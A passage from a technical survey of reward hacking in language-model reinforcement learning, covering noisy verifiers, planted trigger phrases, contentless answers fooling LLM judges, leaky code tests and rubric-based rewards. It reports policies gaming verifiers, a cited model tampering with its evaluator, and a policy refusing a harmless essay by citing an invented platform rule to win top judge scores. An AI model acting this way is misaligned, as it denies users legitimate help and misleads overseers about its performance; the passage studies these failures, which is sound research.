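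The formula also suggests that false positives do more damage than false negatives when most answers are wrong. For a policy that is right 10% of the time, a verifier with a false negative rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% has a J of 0.3 and a J/σ of 0.89. Swapping the two rates leaves J unchanged but reduces J/σ to 0.62. Experiments by Rad and colleagues are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, accuracy in those experiments reached 16.0% when false negatives dominated and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% without noise.

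In this theory, if J is above 0, noise changes only how fast the policy learns. But real training runs end before a policy trained with noise has caught up to one trained without it, and many include a KL penalty. As with the length correction, a weaker reward under the same penalty leaves the policy closer to its starting point, and further training does not remove this difference.

Other studies in the survey show that J predicts the outcome only roughly. In one, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean, yet a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. In another, a Qwen mathematics model improved by 21.4 points when trained on random rewards, although J was 0. Most of that gain disappeared on newer problems. The model could reconstruct more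 than half of the MATH-500 problems from their openings, so it had probably seen them before. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and results from this family may not carry over to others.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If errors are random and a developer knows how common they are, arithmetic can undo their average effect without a better verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do it. The backward correction replaces each reward r by

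(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would under a perfect verifier. The correction makes training less stable when J is small, because dividing by J also magnifies chance variation. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

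The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It weights accepted answers by FN and rejected ones by FN − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The average weight is then 0 for correct answers and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. The policy learns by moving away from wrong answers, and on average it moves in the same direction as it would with true rewards.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate by sending a small language model a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They call this step an appeal. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

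| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Model-based verifier | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The model-based verifier was worse than the rigid rule for every policy, and it left the Llama model less accurate than before training. Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four policies, but the forward correction improved it for all four. One possible reason is that an appeal that wrongly succeeds rewards a particular wrong answer, while a mistake in the estimated rate only shifts the weights that all answers share.

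Both corrections also worked when the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format. But they rely on average rates, so they don't protect against errors the policy can trigger. The backward correction would even raise the reward for a triggered false acceptance from 1 to 1.29. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method against exploitable errors, and the forward correction failed in a study where the wrong reference answers came from the policy's own typical mistakes.

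### Why an average error rate can mislead

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.85. It also accepts any answer containing a certain marker, which appears in 1% of the starting policy's answers. Including those answers lowers J only to 0.84. An audit of 1,000 answers would contain about ten with the marker, and a developer could easily overlook them.

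If the policy answers 20% of questions correctly, an answer without the marker earns 0.22 on average, and one with the marker earns 1. As training makes the marker more common, J falls. Once every answer contains the marker, the verifier accepts everything, J is 0 and learning stops. The outcome is worse if writing the marker also makes the answer wrong. Nearly all wrong answers may then contain the marker and earn 1, while correct answers without it earn only 0.9. J is then −0.1, and training favours wrong answers.

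J therefore depends on both the verifier and the set of answers. A developer who measures J on the audit distribution learns little about its value on the policy-induced distribution, unless the errors are random.

### Planted triggers

Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting errors in a perfect verifier for long sums with decimals. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 21% and 16% accuracy, and then tested the trained policies on 500 new sums.

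| Planted error | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
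| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen policy's score by 3.4 points. The policy lost its ability to add when the verifier's only fault was accepting answers with the word "python". Accepting "Certainly" had a very different effect, because policies that learned to write it put it at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. Policies that learned to write "python" produced computer code followed by an invented output, which was almost always wrong.

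Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage under a perfect verifier of the answers that contain a phrase. It is positive when those answers are correct more often than other answers to the same question. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one policy for each. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase that the verifier always accepted | Share of initial answers containing it | Conditional advantage | Share of correct answers after training |
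|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that occurred in good solutions spread through the policy's answers and stopped accuracy from rising further. Phrases linked to bad solutions caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but rarer ones tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. A developer could calculate how common a phrase is and how strongly it is linked to good or bad solutions before training, but only by knowing which phrase to look for and which answers are correct.

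The policy also has to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a perfect verifier. This is probably because correct sums were always rewarded, so learning to add earned more reward than using a trigger that worked half the time.

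False rejections were much less harmful, even when a verifier rejected nearly all correct answers. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer in English. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo policy inserted repeated English words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can often escape a false rejection by changing how it writes, and the verifier still rewards only correct answers.

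Another experiment shows that a verifier with a lower error rate can train worse policies. The researchers narrowed the verifier that accepted answers close to the true value, so that it accepted only close answers on one side of that value. The narrower verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policies did worse, perhaps because the reward pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates.

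The task was simple and the triggers were artificial, which limits how far these figures apply to ordinary verifiers. But the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse appeared with three random seeds, with other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Answers with no content

Model-based verifiers have triggers that nobody planted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found some when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were only a phrase announcing a solution. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it had been given the reference answer.

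The researchers then submitted ten responses with no content, such as single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, to a range of verifiers on five sets of questions. They also measured how well each verifier's judgments of ordinary answers matched people's, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model used as verifier | Contentless responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
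|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a verifier and patched | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B would pass most audits, because it agreed closely with people and judged 94.3% of answers correctly on a public benchmark for verifiers. But those checks use ordinary answers, which contain a solution, and the policy had learned to leave the solution out.

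Common ways to improve a verifier's judgement did not reliably help. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question and showing only the response and the reference answer worked far better for mathematics, cutting the 72B model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many such answers are hard to judge without the question.

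For the patch, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary training examples and made sure none of the ten test responses was among them. As the table shows, ordinary training as a verifier had already removed most of the weakness, and the patch removed most of the rest with little effect on agreement with people.

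However, Zhao and colleagues tested the patched verifier only on fixed responses. Gupta and Joshi found no test of it against a policy in training, but they describe a later study in which Tung-Ling Li and colleagues tested a similar remedy that way. Li's group searched for inputs that a verifier wrongly accepted, retrained the verifier on them and trained policies against it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two datasets. Over ten seeds, the median number of false acceptances in a run fell from 168 to 40. A fresh search still found inputs that the retrained verifiers accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

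This is close to what Karpathy guessed about retraining a judge on its failures. The new verifier still had flaws, but the policies no longer exploited them badly enough to collapse. In terms of the toy recurrence, r was well below 1 and e was above zero. The evidence covers only one combination of policy and verifier, and with longer training, a policy might learn to exploit the remaining flaws.

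### Tests that accept wrong programs

Test suites for code also accept certain wrong answers every time, so their errors are systematic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether policies learn to exploit these errors. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP collection. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a different set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main comparison and its threshold before collecting the data.

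The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, but the extra reward did not correspond to any difference in skill. Zhang scored both groups on new tasks with the larger test sets, and the policies trained on the larger sets were ahead by only 0.20 points. The 95% upper bound was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

Some of the extra reward went to correct programs that failed the larger test sets for reasons such as faulty tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and classified 47.57% as definitely wrong. The policies were therefore rewarded for real mistakes, but these mistakes did not become more common during training. The untrained model already made the same kinds of errors. On the task that produced the most lasting errors, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different.

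GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either over the other. In about 12% of the groups where anything passed, all the passing programs were wrong, so training reinforced only errors. But those errors had no shared marker. A program that mishandles one task's rare inputs is of no use on the next task, whereas a stock opening phrase can work on every question. Training reinforces an exploit far more often when it works across many prompts.

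Zhang could also predict where the false acceptances would occur. Zhang used 16 programs per task from the untrained model to estimate how often each task's tests accepted a program that failed the larger set. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with false acceptances during training. In two other model families, false acceptances were also predictable and did not increase with training.

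The result offers developers limited reassurance. Training raised accuracy on new tasks by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The runs lasted 400 steps with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find a pattern in the tests that these policies missed. A policy that can edit the test files has a much more general exploit. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model with that kind of access ended up tampering with its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

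### Rewarding each step

An answer checker gives full reward to a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. Process reward models are meant to correct this by scoring each step of the reasoning, but they are trained on labels that also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known public collection, are wrong.

In one study, researchers trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased its solutions. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a large part of that gain had come from wording. This test reveals credit for a surface marker without anyone having to grade the solutions. The same study found that one process reward model resisted a deliberate search for deceptive inputs but still failed when a policy was trained against it.

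A process reward model can do more harm than the fault it was meant to fix. In another study, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K after training with a process reward model as its main reward. The researchers avoided this problem by using the step scores only when every answer to a question was wrong. In that case an answer checker gives all the answers equal rewards, which provide no training signal. Once the policy finds a correct answer, training uses the checker's rewards instead.

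### Rare, extreme errors and the KL penalty

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of errors they have not found. Whether this works depends partly on how extreme the errors get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and compare heavy-tailed errors with light-tailed ones. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

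Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like its starting model, raises its average reward by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. Writing answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. In the limit, the average reward grows without bound while the KL divergence goes to zero and the true reward stays where it started.

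Light-tailed errors do not allow this. If the chance of an error above t falls as e⁻ᵗ, writing answers with errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of almost 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Rewarding length violates it, for instance, because longer answers also tend to be better.

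The theorem for heavy tails proves that bad policies with tiny KL divergences exist, but not that training will find them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also appeared to be light-tailed. For example, the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses roughly followed a bell curve. The highest-scoring text they could find was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

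A verifier that awards only 0 or 1 cannot produce extreme errors, but a KL penalty may still fail to stop a policy from exploiting a marker that triggers acceptance. The verifier from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers, 5% of wrong ones and everything with a marker that starts in 1% of answers. Moving all the probability to marked answers gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The best policy again weights each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / KL coefficient). If 20% of the starting answers are correct, a coefficient of 0.01 puts the marker in more than 99.9% of the best policy's answers. A coefficient of 0.1 reduces that to about 12%, and nearly all the other answers are correct, because correct answers were 20 times as common as marked ones at the start. On a question that the starting model never answers correctly, the marker appears in about 99% of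 answers even with a coefficient of 0.1.

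## Language models as judges, and judges trained by other judges

Essays and medical advice have no reference answer for a verifier to use, so developers often train the policy on a language-model judge's scores instead. Unlike a fixed rule, a judge can assess relevance or tone, but its standard of quality often comes from another judge.

### How developers make a judge

The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model with a prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a whole-number score from 0 to 9 and lists rules, such as putting faithful execution of the instruction before level of detail. Nobody trains such a model to judge, so its scores depend on what it learned about good answers in earlier training. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues cite studies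 in which prompted judges favoured long answers, certain styles and answers in a particular position.

Developers can also fine-tune a judge using pairs of answers for which they already have a verdict. A teacher model writes explanations and verdicts for each pair, and the developers sort these by whether the verdict is right. The judge then learns to imitate the right ones, or to make them more likely than the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can do without the teacher by rewarding the judge directly for a right verdict. When a task has no reference answer, an annotator or another model decides which verdict is "right".

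A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to copy a stronger judge's written reasoning and scores. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (judge's score − stronger judge's score)² / 81

so a score that is three points off still earns 0.89. A stronger model can also grade the reasoning itself. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a judge that checks users' requests against a list of rules and earns part of its reward from another model's rating of its reasoning. The paper acknowledges that this rater has biases of its own about style and content.

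The last common method gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, such as "states the maximum daily dose". The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wₖ sₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Another language model usually writes the rubric, and developers can train that model too. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the rubric writer earns 1 when its rubric ranks two answers as a human annotator did and −1 when it does not, with a small bonus for brevity.

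| Judge | Proxy for quality |
|---|---|
| Prompted | The model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt |
| Fine-tuned | Verdicts of annotators or of a stronger judge |
| Reasoning | A stronger judge's scores, and often its written reasoning |
| Rubric-based | Criteria that a model derives from reference answers or human preferences |

All four fit the regress argument's first premise, as does a less common design in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), where the judge estimates the probability that an answer came from a collection of reference answers. The judge's proxy is resemblance to those answers, but its developers keep retraining it alongside the policy, so the policy's target keeps changing. Training on this signal alone matched or beat training with a verifier on arithmetic, code and chemistry, and the paper names the continued retraining as a key ingredient.

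### Training against a copy of a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains against a judge that learned from another judge. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, had the same role as the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' work. It scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores, either directly or after reasoning. The largest reasoning judge had 8 billion parameters because of the cost.

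The researchers trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, using instructions the judges had not trained on. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 further instructions.

Most of the policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge's scores for them had collapsed by the end of training. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the Llama policy, and none of them prevented the collapse.

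Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also approached the maximum score, but this time the gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Judging by these figures alone, the Goodhart gap had largely closed.

The answers were useless. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented rule banning essays and personal development plans. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers read about 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

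The judge's prompt already had a rule against answers written to get a high score, because the researchers had seen such attempts in a pilot study. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, many of which are about software or mathematics. The other two policies did not reach comparable scores.

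Another Llama policy was trained against a reasoning judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one. It did well on both parts, with 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers restated the user's instruction with extra requirements and then met those requirements. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which biased it towards the policy's answer.

### Agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome

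Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the gold judge's on 738 answers from ordinary models. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores high at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | Yes |
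| 8B, copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | No |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | No |

The gold judge rejected the policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table, but approved those trained with one of the judges that had the lowest. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet only the one that had copied the gold judge's reasoning led to policies with high gold scores.

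The gold judge wrote a separate rubric for each instruction for the non-reasoning judges to use. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 and the fine-tuned 14B judge's by about two points. Policies still learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge.

Reasoning alone was not enough. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge, improved the gold scores only slightly. Policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge lost gold score as training went on, though less severely than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size. Policies also did worse on average when their 8B judges had been trained on shorter reasoning from the gold judge, with a mean of 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982.

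A likely explanation is that a judge can agree with the gold judge on ordinary answers by using a shortcut, and the policy then learns to write answers where the shortcut fails.

### What the reasoning judges passed on

The experiment has two gaps, one between the training judge and the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and one between the gold judge and what users want. Copying the gold judge's reasoning nearly closed the first gap but left the second large. The policies never trained against gpt-oss-120b, but they trained against a good copy of it and so found answers that it overrated.

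This fits the regress argument closely, because the correction brought the judge closer to the one above it, which had the same weakness. But gpt-oss-120b largely did not share the non-reasoning judges' errors, and it caught the policies that exploited them. So a higher-level judge can expose errors that it does not share with the judge below, but it can expose fewer of them as the lower judge becomes a closer copy.

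The experiment has only one gold judge, and the target was that judge's approval, not human ratings. Refusing to write a harmless essay clearly fails the user, but without human ratings the results can't show whether the slow gains before step 700 were real improvements. Training might also have produced better answers with a gold judge that resisted invented policies, although GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that gpt-oss-120b is not unusual in accepting them. The exploit is not a typical surface marker either, since good answers rarely cite an invented policy. Like the contentless openers that fooled model-based verifiers, it can work without any connection to quality.

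### A judge for the judge's verdicts

An obvious remedy for a flawed judge is a second judge that assesses its verdicts. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried this with a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in every role. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer eleven times, giving a score out of five with an explanation. Then, as a "meta-judge", it compared pairs of its own judgments and decided which was more accurate. Training used the best and worst answers to improve its writing and the best and worst judgments to improve its judging. The only human labels were some ranked answers used at the start.

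On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. Without the meta-judge, the same procedure reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge seems to have added about four points.

However, the meta-judge quickly developed strong biases.

| How often the meta-judge chose | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
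| The judgment that gave the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The judgment it read first, when the scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |

It also favoured longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long. They had tried to offset the position bias by showing each pair in both orders and weighting the results, but the bias persisted.

The preference for high scores could reinforce itself because the same model served as judge and meta-judge. A meta-judge that picks the higher score trains the judge to give higher scores, and here each round of training also changed the meta-judge. After two rounds, the average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in those two rounds and used the last two to train the model to write answers.

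The evidence that the judge itself improved is mixed. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. The researchers also had each model pick its best and worst answers from a fixed set and asked GPT-4 whether it agreed. After four rounds, agreement was 64.5% both with and without the meta-judge. On pairs that GPT-4 chose first, the model trained with the meta-judge had higher agreement, at 57.4% against 53.0%.

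In terms of the toy recurrence, e grew from round to round because nothing outside the model kept the meta-judge's standard from changing. The policy still improved by GPT-4's measure over the four rounds tested, so the new errors did not cancel the gains. This was a small model from 2024, and a meta-judge trained separately on human verdicts might behave differently.

### How fine-tuned judges age

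Even if no policy trains against a judge, the judge can become less accurate as newer models replace the ones whose answers it learned from. Singh and colleagues measured this on questions with known answers, so they could check every verdict. They divided nine language models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger group. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker models answered 17% to 26% correctly and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

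The researchers fine-tuned three base models as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of that drop could be because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining from scratch on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on the same test pairs by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least some of the loss came from outdated training data.

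The retrained judges did about as well as the outdated ones on older answers from the weaker models, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Developers may not need to retrain from scratch. For two of the three base models, continuing to train the old judge on new answers gave almost the same accuracy on those answers as full retraining.

Judges had more trouble with new questions than with new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to questions they had. The largest drop was 10.2 points.

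A judge in a training run faces a more adversarial change than this, because the policy, unlike the newer models in the study, is trained to score well with it. Retraining was also easier in the study than it would be for essays or advice, because the answer key supplied correct verdicts for the new answers. Without a key, the new verdicts have to come from people or from another judge, which can pass on weaknesses such as those of gpt-oss-120b to the judge it trains.

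### What rubrics correct

A rubric should make it harder for a policy to earn credit for a surface marker. For example, if a criterion requires the maximum daily dose, a confident tone alone won't meet it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports strong gains in medicine and science from training on rubrics written for each prompt. It also reports that these rubrics brought judges of different sizes into closer agreement with human preferences. Using one fixed list of general criteria worked less well because the list missed what particular prompts required.

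Agreement with human preferences is an imperfect test of whether a judge has stopped crediting markers, since the annotators may credit them too. A language model also still has to decide whether each criterion is met. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in that decision to see whether a policy would find them. A Qwen3-4B policy received a rubric judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen marker. The researchers tested four markers (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout), each on a set of general instructions and a set of health questions.

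The policy learned to exploit the marker in six of the eight runs, while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The researchers suspect the marker was too rare in the other two runs for the policy to discover it in time.

How soon exploitation began depended on whether the marker already occurred in successful answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful answer contains the marker by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

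| Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| | 0.86 | 301 |
| | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| | 0.91 | 91 |
| | 0.57 | 460 |

The order is the same in both tasks, although there are only six runs. Egashira and colleagues found that planted phrases spread more readily when they occurred in good solutions. Surface markers by definition tend to accompany quality, so a policy should find them early.

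The planted bias toward self-praise did the most damage. On the health benchmark, the policy trained with it scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. On general instructions, the self-praising policy also did worst on the main test, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluating model may share some of the planted preferences.

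### Wrong credit from the rubric judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b deciding which criteria each answer met. A panel of three frontier models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but only for evaluation. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the policy had newly gained credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

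This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It stayed between 15% and 28% with gpt-oss-120b and showed no upward trend. The stronger judge also led to better results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked on that benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

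GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the better judge, but both made much the same kinds of error. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied the required content, or when it covered the right topic without making the required claim.

gpt-oss-120b also looks better in these runs than in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. One possible reason is that a refusal contains none of the facts a medical rubric requires, whereas a judge that gives a single overall score can treat refusal as the right response. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different policies and training data.

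Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker judge, it stopped improving around when the panel's reward peaked, while the training judge's own score kept rising. But because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

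### Accurate judges and incomplete rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that argues for rubrics over single scores, cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria will completely fail to capture some possible true reward. Like the claim that every corrector has some error, the proof does not establish how large the gap is in practice.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

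They suggest that the balance of the criteria explains this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. On a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine for particular facts and one for making no false statements, an answer with four of the facts and no false statements scores 0.5. A longer answer with seven of the facts and a dangerous dosage error scores 0.7, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

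The better judge still removed more than half of the damage, but training left the policy worse than it started. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, overall quality without rubrics fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with gpt-oss-120b. The evidence comes from single training runs, and the panel may have biases of its own. For example, it might be biased against long answers, as some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were. But a separate count of factual claims also found an increase in incorrect ones.

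*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that length is the wrong target for a correction here, even though the trained policies wrote much longer answers. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore their appropriateness, and changing the criteria's weights did not help either. A KL penalty restored it only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, so the paper attributes the decline to the way the reward adds up separate criteria.

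Other remedies leave that addition in place. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy has no fixed list to satisfy. This may help against errors tied to particular criteria, but if 90% of the weight rewards adding content, a random half of the criteria will usually reward it to a similar degree. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts, which could add missing penalties if the repair process detects their absence.

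*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes an alternative to ordinary rubric training that combines the separate criteria into a structured protocol. When answers were limited to the same number of tokens, the policy trained with this protocol won 83% of the decided blind comparisons with ordinary rubric training in medicine and 79% in science. Simpler ways of combining the criteria worked nearly as well in dialogue, but in science they recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the full protocol, because a judge that must check many substantive derivations at once becomes overloaded.

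## Critics, debate and critiques of critiques

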